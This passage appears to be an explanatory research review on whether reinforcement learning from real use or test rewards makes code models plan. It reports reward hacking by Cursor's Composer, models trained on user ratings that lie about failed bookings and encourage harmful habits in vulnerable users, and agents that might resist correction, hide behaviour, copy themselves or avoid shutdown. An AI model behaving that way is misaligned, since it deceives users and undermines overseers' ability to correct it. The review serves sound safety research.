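If the later edit counts toward the question's score, and each question carries a small penalty, training favours asking only about the ambiguous request. If the score ignores the later edit, training favours asking about both requests. Cursor describes the flaw in its reward in less detail, but says the incentive to ask never reversed, as in the last column.

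In both cases, Composer learned a way to avoid a score, which has nothing to do with what its code did in users' projects. Users' reactions could in principle have reflected any of those effects. The range of effects a reward could reflect is therefore a poor guide to what the model learns to pursue.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on real use offers more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that hacking is harder to get away with there. In simulation, a model that cheats on its tests gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done. If the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better, and each attempted exploit reveals a flaw that developers can fix.

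Cursor's own examples only partly support this argument. People who received a broken tool call instead of a solution were presumably annoyed, but their annoyance didn't affect the reward. Cursor noticed the needless questions by monitoring how often the model made edits, not because the reward fell. Real use did produce a visible symptom, but employees still had to find it and work out its cause.

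Users can also react only to what they see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the problem. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of making it.

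In another setting, users described their problems as if to a therapist. Even when only 2% of users gave good ratings for encouraging a harmful habit, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage the habit, while it treated the others appropriately. The researchers had given the vulnerable users background descriptions that suggested gullibility, so these users may have been easier to recognise than real people would be. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would have seen an improvement. Training the model on safety data at the same time did little to reduce the harm, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

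Williams and colleagues also let the trained models reason in a hidden scratchpad. Some of the reasoning fit a strategy for manipulating the user, but mostly the models justified whatever training had rewarded. So a model can learn to exploit people's reactions without planning to, as Composer may have done with broken tool calls.

Cursor's argument is strongest where a fault shows up quickly. A function that returns the expected answer only for the test inputs will probably fail as soon as a user tries it on real data. But a missing security check may go unnoticed for months while the user keeps the edit. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, so if the shop doesn't run its migration until the following week, the model will already have been rewarded for the script that locks the customer table.

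### When training can reward changing the users

Rewards from real use also differ from tests because the model's output can change the people who provide the next reward. A programmer who gets used to good suggestions might start to accept them without reading them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when training teaches a system to exploit such effects. In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it wouldn't. The system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

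Suppose a news site scores a recommendation system on how well it predicts which articles people will click. The system could improve by making better predictions or by driving away the readers who are hardest to predict. The incentive to drive readers away is present in both training methods below, but may stay hidden in one of them:

- a method that scores each prediction separately and gives no credit for changes in who visits later
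- a method that compares whole systems after they have run for a while and copies the best

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a program plays against its own previous move:

| | It defected last round | It cooperated last round |
|---|---|---|
| It defects now | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| It cooperates now | −1 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. A program that always defects therefore averages −0.5, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. When the researchers trained programs with a policy gradient that counted only the current round's reward, the programs almost always learned to defect. The researchers then trained many programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, in part because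 those that had cooperated in the previous round scored higher.

Each program was a single adjustable number, so none could plan. Selection between programs was enough to favour behaviour that helped in later rounds. So if a code model's behaviour earns more reward by changing its users over several weeks, that is not good evidence that the model plans that far ahead.

In Jain's formula for training Tab, the situations in which the model makes suggestions come from a fixed source, so a suggestion gets no credit for changing how the user behaves next month. But a company also chooses between versions of a model, and that choice could work like the selection between programs. Suppose users accept 30% of version A's suggestions every week. They accept 29% of version B's at first, but 35% after a month, because they have stopped reading the suggestions. If each user stays with one version, a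 comparison at the end of the month favours B.

If the company assigned a version at random for every request, both versions would serve the same users, and B would lose this advantage. Krueger and colleagues propose a similar remedy called context swapping, which rotates the programs through copies of the environment so that none benefits from the changes it made. It nearly eliminated the problem in most of their simple tests but did not work in a simulated news service. There, adding selection between systems made predictions more accurate and changed readers' interests more, although at accuracies below 60% the systems changed readers less than ordinary training did. Cursor's posts report no such changes in its users.

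### Clicks, purchases and incidents

Companies ultimately care about results beyond a user's next response. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on one such result, though it wrote advertisements, not code. Advertisers on Facebook had often tried several texts with the same image and audience. The researchers used the results to train a reward model that scores how effective a text is likely to be. They then used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model to write high-scoring texts, and added a length penalty because the texts were getting too long.

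In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers, those who had the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view (roughly 3.3% versus 3.1%) than those who had a model trained to imitate good ads. This is good evidence that training can improve a result in the outside world, but little evidence about planning. The model had no access to people's responses to its texts, and training gave each text a single score as its reward, much as test-based training does with each program.

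Jiang and colleagues chose clicks even though advertisers mostly want purchases, because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Two texts with click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% each need about 62,000 views before the difference between the rates is twice its standard error. If one click in 50 led to a purchase, the same comparison for purchases would take about 3.2 million views per text. Serious software incidents are also rare, so a reward based on them would have the same problem, and a shop may run a particular migration only once.

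### The proposal to reward results in the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose going much further, with "grounded" rewards that measure what actually happened, such as profit, sales, error rates or energy consumption. They argue that when people judge an AI's actions in advance, the AI can't discover strategies that those people fail to appreciate. Agents would learn continually over months or years, and might accept a short-term loss for a long-term goal.

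"Welcome to the Era of Experience" cites a hypothesis that maximising even one reward signal in a complex environment could be enough to produce general intelligence, because success would require so many skills. This is close to the argument that training on varied tasks favours agents that plan. But the paper also suggests building a world model that predicts the consequences of the agent's actions, and applying planning methods to it. If an agent built this way could plan, that would not be evidence that rewards alone produce planning.

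Silver and Sutton suggest keeping such agents under control by using users' feedback to adjust the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network might combine the user's heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, then change the combination if the user is unhappy with the results. An agent told to make paperclips would get a different reward once people showed concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They say this would often correct a bad reward but can't guarantee a perfect one.

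Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that a capable agent could exploit any of these signals. It might attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force people to give positive feedback. Changing the mix of signals would not help if every available mix rewards something dangerous.

Byrnes agrees that developers can currently fix such problems by training an agent, watching what it does, and changing the reward when it misbehaves. Cursor did this with the broken tool calls and the clarifying questions, and also in Composer 2's simulated training, where it sometimes added rewards to correct habits such as leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. Byrnes expects the method to keep working for a while, then fail catastrophically once an agent plans well enough to treat its developers' corrections as another obstacle. Such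 an agent might hide its behaviour or copy itself elsewhere.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the agent predicts the correction and prefers to avoid it. Cursor's successful fixes can't settle this, because both sides would expect them to work on today's models. Byrnes is also warning about future agents trained mostly by reinforcement learning, not about current language models, whose apparent friendliness he finds easier to trust.

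He concedes that short-term rewards might reduce the danger, but says the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive would be lost. Composer's rewards are still short-term by this standard. But Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user responds, and they are adapting the training so that the user judges a complete result instead of a single edit.

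## Whether reinforcement learning adds planning or selects habits learned from text

Byrnes warns about agents that treat their developers' corrections as obstacles, but he finds models that learned mainly from human text easier to trust, so his warning depends on where an agent's abilities come from. Code models also get reinforcement learning, but the text they learn from includes records of programmers' planning. A model could therefore learn from text alone to back up a database table before a step it can't undo. If a model learned to plan from text, rewarding it for passing tests may only affect when it plans.

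Rewards could still train the model to use this planning to pass tests. But the model would have learned to plan along with the reasons people give for planning, such as not wanting to lose customers' data.

### The case that imitation still does most of the work

In 2026, Byrnes argued that language models still get their abilities mostly from imitation. He accepts that reinforcement learning makes them much more useful, and that companies pay for it because it works.

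Part of Byrnes's case concerns how much a model can learn from a given amount of computation. When a model trains on text, it can learn something from every token, because the software compares its prediction with what a person wrote. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per episode, even though a coding agent's episode may run to 100,000 tokens. It carries less when passes are rare (about 0.54 bits if one attempt in eight passes). He estimates that even if developers spent half their computation on reinforcement learning, it might supply only 0.01% of the information that training puts into the model.

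However, some bits of information affect a model's behavior much more than others. As one reader replied, a model learns from text which pastry a particular bakery is known for, but that fact has no bearing on how the model behaves. A preference for passing tests, or a habit of checking consequences before acting, might take very little information to specify. Byrnes agrees that facts about bakeries are irrelevant, but says that models also learn dispositions from text. A model that has only learned to continue text may follow "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once it can use tools, such continuations can become actions.

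Byrnes also points to the reasoning that models write before they answer. The reward usually doesn't depend on this text, so reinforcement learning does little to keep it readable. If reinforcement learning had replaced what models learned from text, their reasoning would probably have become shorthand that people couldn't follow. Current models' reasoning is sometimes strange, but people can mostly follow it, which is decent evidence that this hasn't happened. It is weaker evidence about planning, because a model could choose its next step in a new way and still describe the step in ordinary English.

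Byrnes tentatively thinks that a model learns from text which moves a reasoner can make, such as backtracking, rechecking an assumption or trying another strategy, and that reinforcement learning teaches it when to make each one. In the CodeRL+ experiments, ordinary test rewards did little to improve models' predictions of what programs do, which fits this view fairly well.

### How much of the model changes

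If reinforcement learning only adjusts when a model uses its existing skills, it might not need to change many of the model's weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include training on preferences. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained for more than 8,000 steps, the figure was 86%. Fine-tuning on worked examples left 6 to 15% of weights unchanged.

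In two cases, the researchers repeated the training on only the weights that had changed and got almost exactly the same model. They suggest that few weights change mainly because the model learns from outputs close to what it would already write, which requires less adjustment than learning from someone else's.

A sparse change can still involve many weights. In a DeepSeek mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, 31.5% of the weights changed, or about 2.2 billion. That is nearly three times as many weights as the whole CodeRL model had in 2022. The changes also reached nearly every layer. But we can't tell from the number of changed weights whether the model learned a new way of choosing actions or slightly different habits.

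In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to two versions of it, SimpleRL and DAPO, that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. At each position in the trained models' solutions to contest problems, they compared the probabilities that the trained and original models gave to possible next tokens. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and 83% for DAPO.

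They then had one model write a solution and replaced its next token with the other model's choice only where the two clearly disagreed.

| Model writing | Source of replacements | Tokens replaced | Correct answers, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SimpleRL | 3.9% | 8 → over 25 |
| SimpleRL | Original | 5.0% | 26 → under 8.3 |
| Original | DAPO | 7.8% | 8 → over 44 |
| DAPO | Original | 10.1% | 45 → under 8.5 |

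A few dozen to a few hundred tokens per solution account for nearly all of the improvement. Even where the models differed, the trained model's most likely token was among the original's top three more than 80% of the time. This supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly selects among outputs the original model might have produced.

The fact that the trained model differs from the original at only a few tokens doesn't show that the selection involves no planning. A decision to copy the addresses in batches takes only a few words, and most of the migration script follows from it. A model that had learned to look ahead when making such decisions would therefore also differ from the original at only a few tokens. The original model also could not have found these decision points alone, because the researchers located them by running both models at every token.

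### What the original model can do in many tries

Another way to find out what reinforcement learning adds is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. If it succeeds with probability p on one try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If training raises the single-try rate to 90%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem before training.

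In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues made this comparison for mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Model | Solved in one try (%) | Solved at least once in 256 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
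| Original | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 updates | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 updates | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 updates | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single try but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with code. Of about 50 contest problems, the original model solved 23 at least once, while a version trained on test results solved 20, only one of which the original had not solved.

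Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning was already present in the original models. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its original however many tries they were given. The code models in this study wrote single programs and never saw the results before finishing. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration, or interaction over many turns might produce new abilities, so their conclusion may not apply to coding agents.

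### Longer training and stricter checks

Nvidia's ProRL is the main counterexample to the view that reinforcement learning only selects habits learned from text. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for unusually long, with several measures to keep its attempts varied, and reported that the trained model succeeded on tasks where the original failed however many attempts it was given.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared ProRL's second version with its original model on each question, allowing 1,024 to 16,384 tries per question. Both models solved 2,388 questions at least once. Only ProRL solved another 48, and only the original solved another 175. Luck would produce some differences in both directions, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

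In a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL succeeded on 96% of first tries and the original model on 12%, but both solved every instance within 2,048 tries. On a few other puzzles, ProRL did better at every number of tries tested. Long training can therefore enable a model to solve new problems, but in this case the model lost the ability to solve more problems than it gained.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, a later study by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), objects that a model given many tries is more likely to guess the right answer. Answers in AIME, a mathematics contest that these studies often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore used another language model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. By this standard,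 the DAPO model did better than the model it was trained from on two years of AIME problems, at every number of tries up to 1,024. On three other sets of problems, it had little or no advantage.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions themselves. They checked six hard AIME problems that the original model had answered correctly and found at least one valid solution for five. This sample is small, but Wen and colleagues relied on an 8-billion-parameter model to judge most of the solutions in theirs.

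Programming results are more informative here, because a program can rarely pass a full set of tests by chance. Wen and colleagues found that two 7-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, AceReason and Skywork-OR1, beat the model they were trained from on contest programming, even when all the models had many tries at each problem. Yue and colleagues found the opposite for code.

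Wu and colleagues tested the same two models on a broader mix of tasks. AceReason gained the ability to answer 28 questions and lost the ability to answer 56, while Skywork-OR1 gained 26 and lost 86. Training can evidently extend the range of problems a model can solve in contest programming while narrowing it elsewhere. Commenters on *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, an overview of this research, suggest that the negative results come from too little training and from methods that let a model's outputs become too uniform.

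The original model in these comparisons had also learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning. The studies therefore measure what more reinforcement learning adds to a model that had already gained some of its benefits through imitation. Byrnes would attribute those benefits to reinforcement learning too.

### Twenty right steps in a row

Part of the dispute is about what should count as a new ability. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right.

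| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 20 right | Average number of tries per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| 50% | about 10⁻⁶ | about 1 million |
| 80% | 1.2% | 87 |
| 95% | 36% | 3 |

Byrnes doubts ProRL's claim that reinforcement learning finds new solutions, because in his view a model that takes familiar steps more reliably hasn't found one. He gives the example of a task that requires many steps in a row. If the model had a 10% chance of getting each step right, no experiment would ever record a success. If reinforcement learning raised that chance to 95%, the model would succeed in more than a third of its attempts, and a comparison over thousands of tries would appear to show a completely new ability.

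The ability is new to a user who needs the task done, because they could not have got a solution from the old model however much they spent. The individual steps matter more for working out where planning comes from. The old model could already take each step, but it chose the right one only a tenth of the time, and planning consists largely of choosing. The trained model may reach 95% through better habits, having learned which step usually fits which situation. If it instead predicts where each step leads, it has begun to plan, even though it learned every step from text.

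Researchers could test part of this by giving the original model the first ten correct steps and measuring how often it takes the eleventh. A rate near 10% would support Byrnes's account of where the steps came from, while a rate near zero would suggest that training had added something the original model lacked. Researchers would also have to change the task so that the usual step no longer works to find out how the trained model chooses its steps.

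If a model has a 10% chance of getting each step of a 20-step task right, training on the full task would produce almost no successes to reinforce. At 80% per step, about 31% of groups of 32 attempts would contain a success. Developers can start the weaker model on shorter tasks. It would complete a two-step task once in 100 tries on average, so about 28% of groups of 32 would contain a success, and it could move on to longer tasks as it improved.

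Byrnes measures the contributions of imitation and reinforcement learning in "bits of selection", where each bit doubles the chance of success. Raising that chance from 0.1% to 90% takes about 10 bits. Raising it from 10% to 95% on each step of the 20-step task takes about 65 bits. Byrnes argues that imitation still provides most of the bits, because random text would have a far smaller chance of solving such a task than the 10⁻²⁰ implied by 10% per step. This seems right, but it doesn't establish which kind of training taught the model to look ahead, because bits of selection only measure how improbable success was at the start.

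### The mathematics of 2026

The experiments by Yue and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters and training methods from 2025 or earlier, so they are now more useful as history than as a guide to the strongest systems. In 2026, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades, including some on the unit distance conjecture (about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart) and the Jacobian conjecture (about when certain algebraic maps can be reversed).

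The models could not have recalled these proofs from text, because nobody had written them. That makes it hard to maintain that language models only repeat what people have done. But reinforcement learning may not have supplied what was new, because companies also train models to imitate expert reasoning and the outputs of stronger models. A commenter on *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* notes that developers interleave these methods with reinforcement learning, which makes its separate effect difficult to identify. A system can also reach a proof with less foresight than a person would need by making many attempts and checking them. To measure what reinforcement learning contributed, researchers would have to run the same search with the model from before that training.

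Byrnes thinks the proofs fit his view because mathematicians can follow them using concepts from existing textbooks. He contrasts them with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which in training runs of up to 72 hours surpassed knowledge that players had built up over centuries. AlphaZero learned without human games, so reinforcement learning can create abilities that aren't in any text. However, its designers built in a procedure for searching ahead, so its planning did not come from rewards alone.

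Yue and colleagues suggest why language models might learn differently from Go programs. There are vastly more possible texts than Go moves, and most texts the model would be unlikely to write are nonsense and fail. The model therefore needs what it learned from text to succeed at all, but this also limits what it explores. An agent that can run commands and see the results might escape this limit more easily than a model that only writes answers.

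### Whether the effects leave the trained task

Even if test rewards mostly select from what a model learned from text, they could still affect its behaviour outside programming. Skills trained in one domain can carry over to others. In controlled experiments reported in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone generalised well to other domains, while versions fine-tuned on examples often lost general abilities.

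Preferences are harder to study. InstrumentalEval is a benchmark of 76 scenarios in which a model might pursue instrumental goals, which are useful for many different ends. For example, the model might try to avoid shutdown, copy itself or hide unwanted behaviour. A second model judges whether each answer expresses such a goal. The benchmark's creators compared OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason by reinforcement learning, with models trained on human feedback.

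Comparing reasoning models with older ones can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that the two also differ in their training data, size, safety training and use of human feedback.

The same confounds affect a result in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time and the reasoning model o1 only 16%. Reasoning models also differ greatly from one another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%, and that a model's developer was a good predictor of how much it cooperated.

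In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the InstrumentalEval scenarios at 16 stages of its training, so they did not have to compare different models.

| Stage of training | Answers judged to express an instrumental goal (%) |
|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 25.0 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2 |
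| After 200 updates with verifiable rewards | 46.1 |
| After 800 updates | 22.4 |
| Final model | 11.8 |

Most of the early rise came before training with verifiable rewards began. The peak at 200 updates is also doubtful, because the rates at the neighbouring stages were 34.2% and 38.2%, and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak. There is stronger evidence for the later fall. Between fine-tuning and the final model, 13 of the 76 answers stopped expressing an instrumental goal and 3 started to. The judges agreed on 88% of the final model's answers, and the rate also fell in a version with 32 billion parameters, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

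Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct answers to mathematics or programming tasks gives a model little reason to deceive people or acquire resources. Someone who expects the effects of test rewards to stay narrow would predict the same. But the model only had to say what it would do in each scenario, and some prompts came close to requesting bad behaviour, such as one with an instruction to include steps that people might not notice. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so if the later versions reasoned for longer, more of their answers may have ended before they reached a decision.

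Reinforcement learning can also change preferences beyond the trained task. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, trained a model to maximise its own payoff in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and it behaved more selfishly than before on other tests, including one where a player decides how much money to share.

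Jiao and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, which gives better evidence that training had an effect than the contrast between o1 and GPT-4o. It doesn't show that the model learned to plan, because a habit of defecting earns as much as planning against an opponent that keeps cooperating. An opponent that retaliates would provide a better test. A model planning for its total payoff should then cooperate for most of a long game, while one with a habit of defecting would continue to defect.

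Neither experiment isolates the effect of rewards for code. OLMo's training covered mathematics and other tasks as well as programming. Jiao and colleagues rewarded their model for taking advantage of another player, which a program doesn't have to do to pass its tests. A closer comparison would reward one copy of a model for writing programs that pass tests and another for correct mathematical answers, then give both the same scenarios and games.

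According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments. Its behaviour changed very little otherwise, though it tended to seek success or reward when that was fairly easy. That tendency could come from planning for the reward or from a broad set of habits for finding loopholes.
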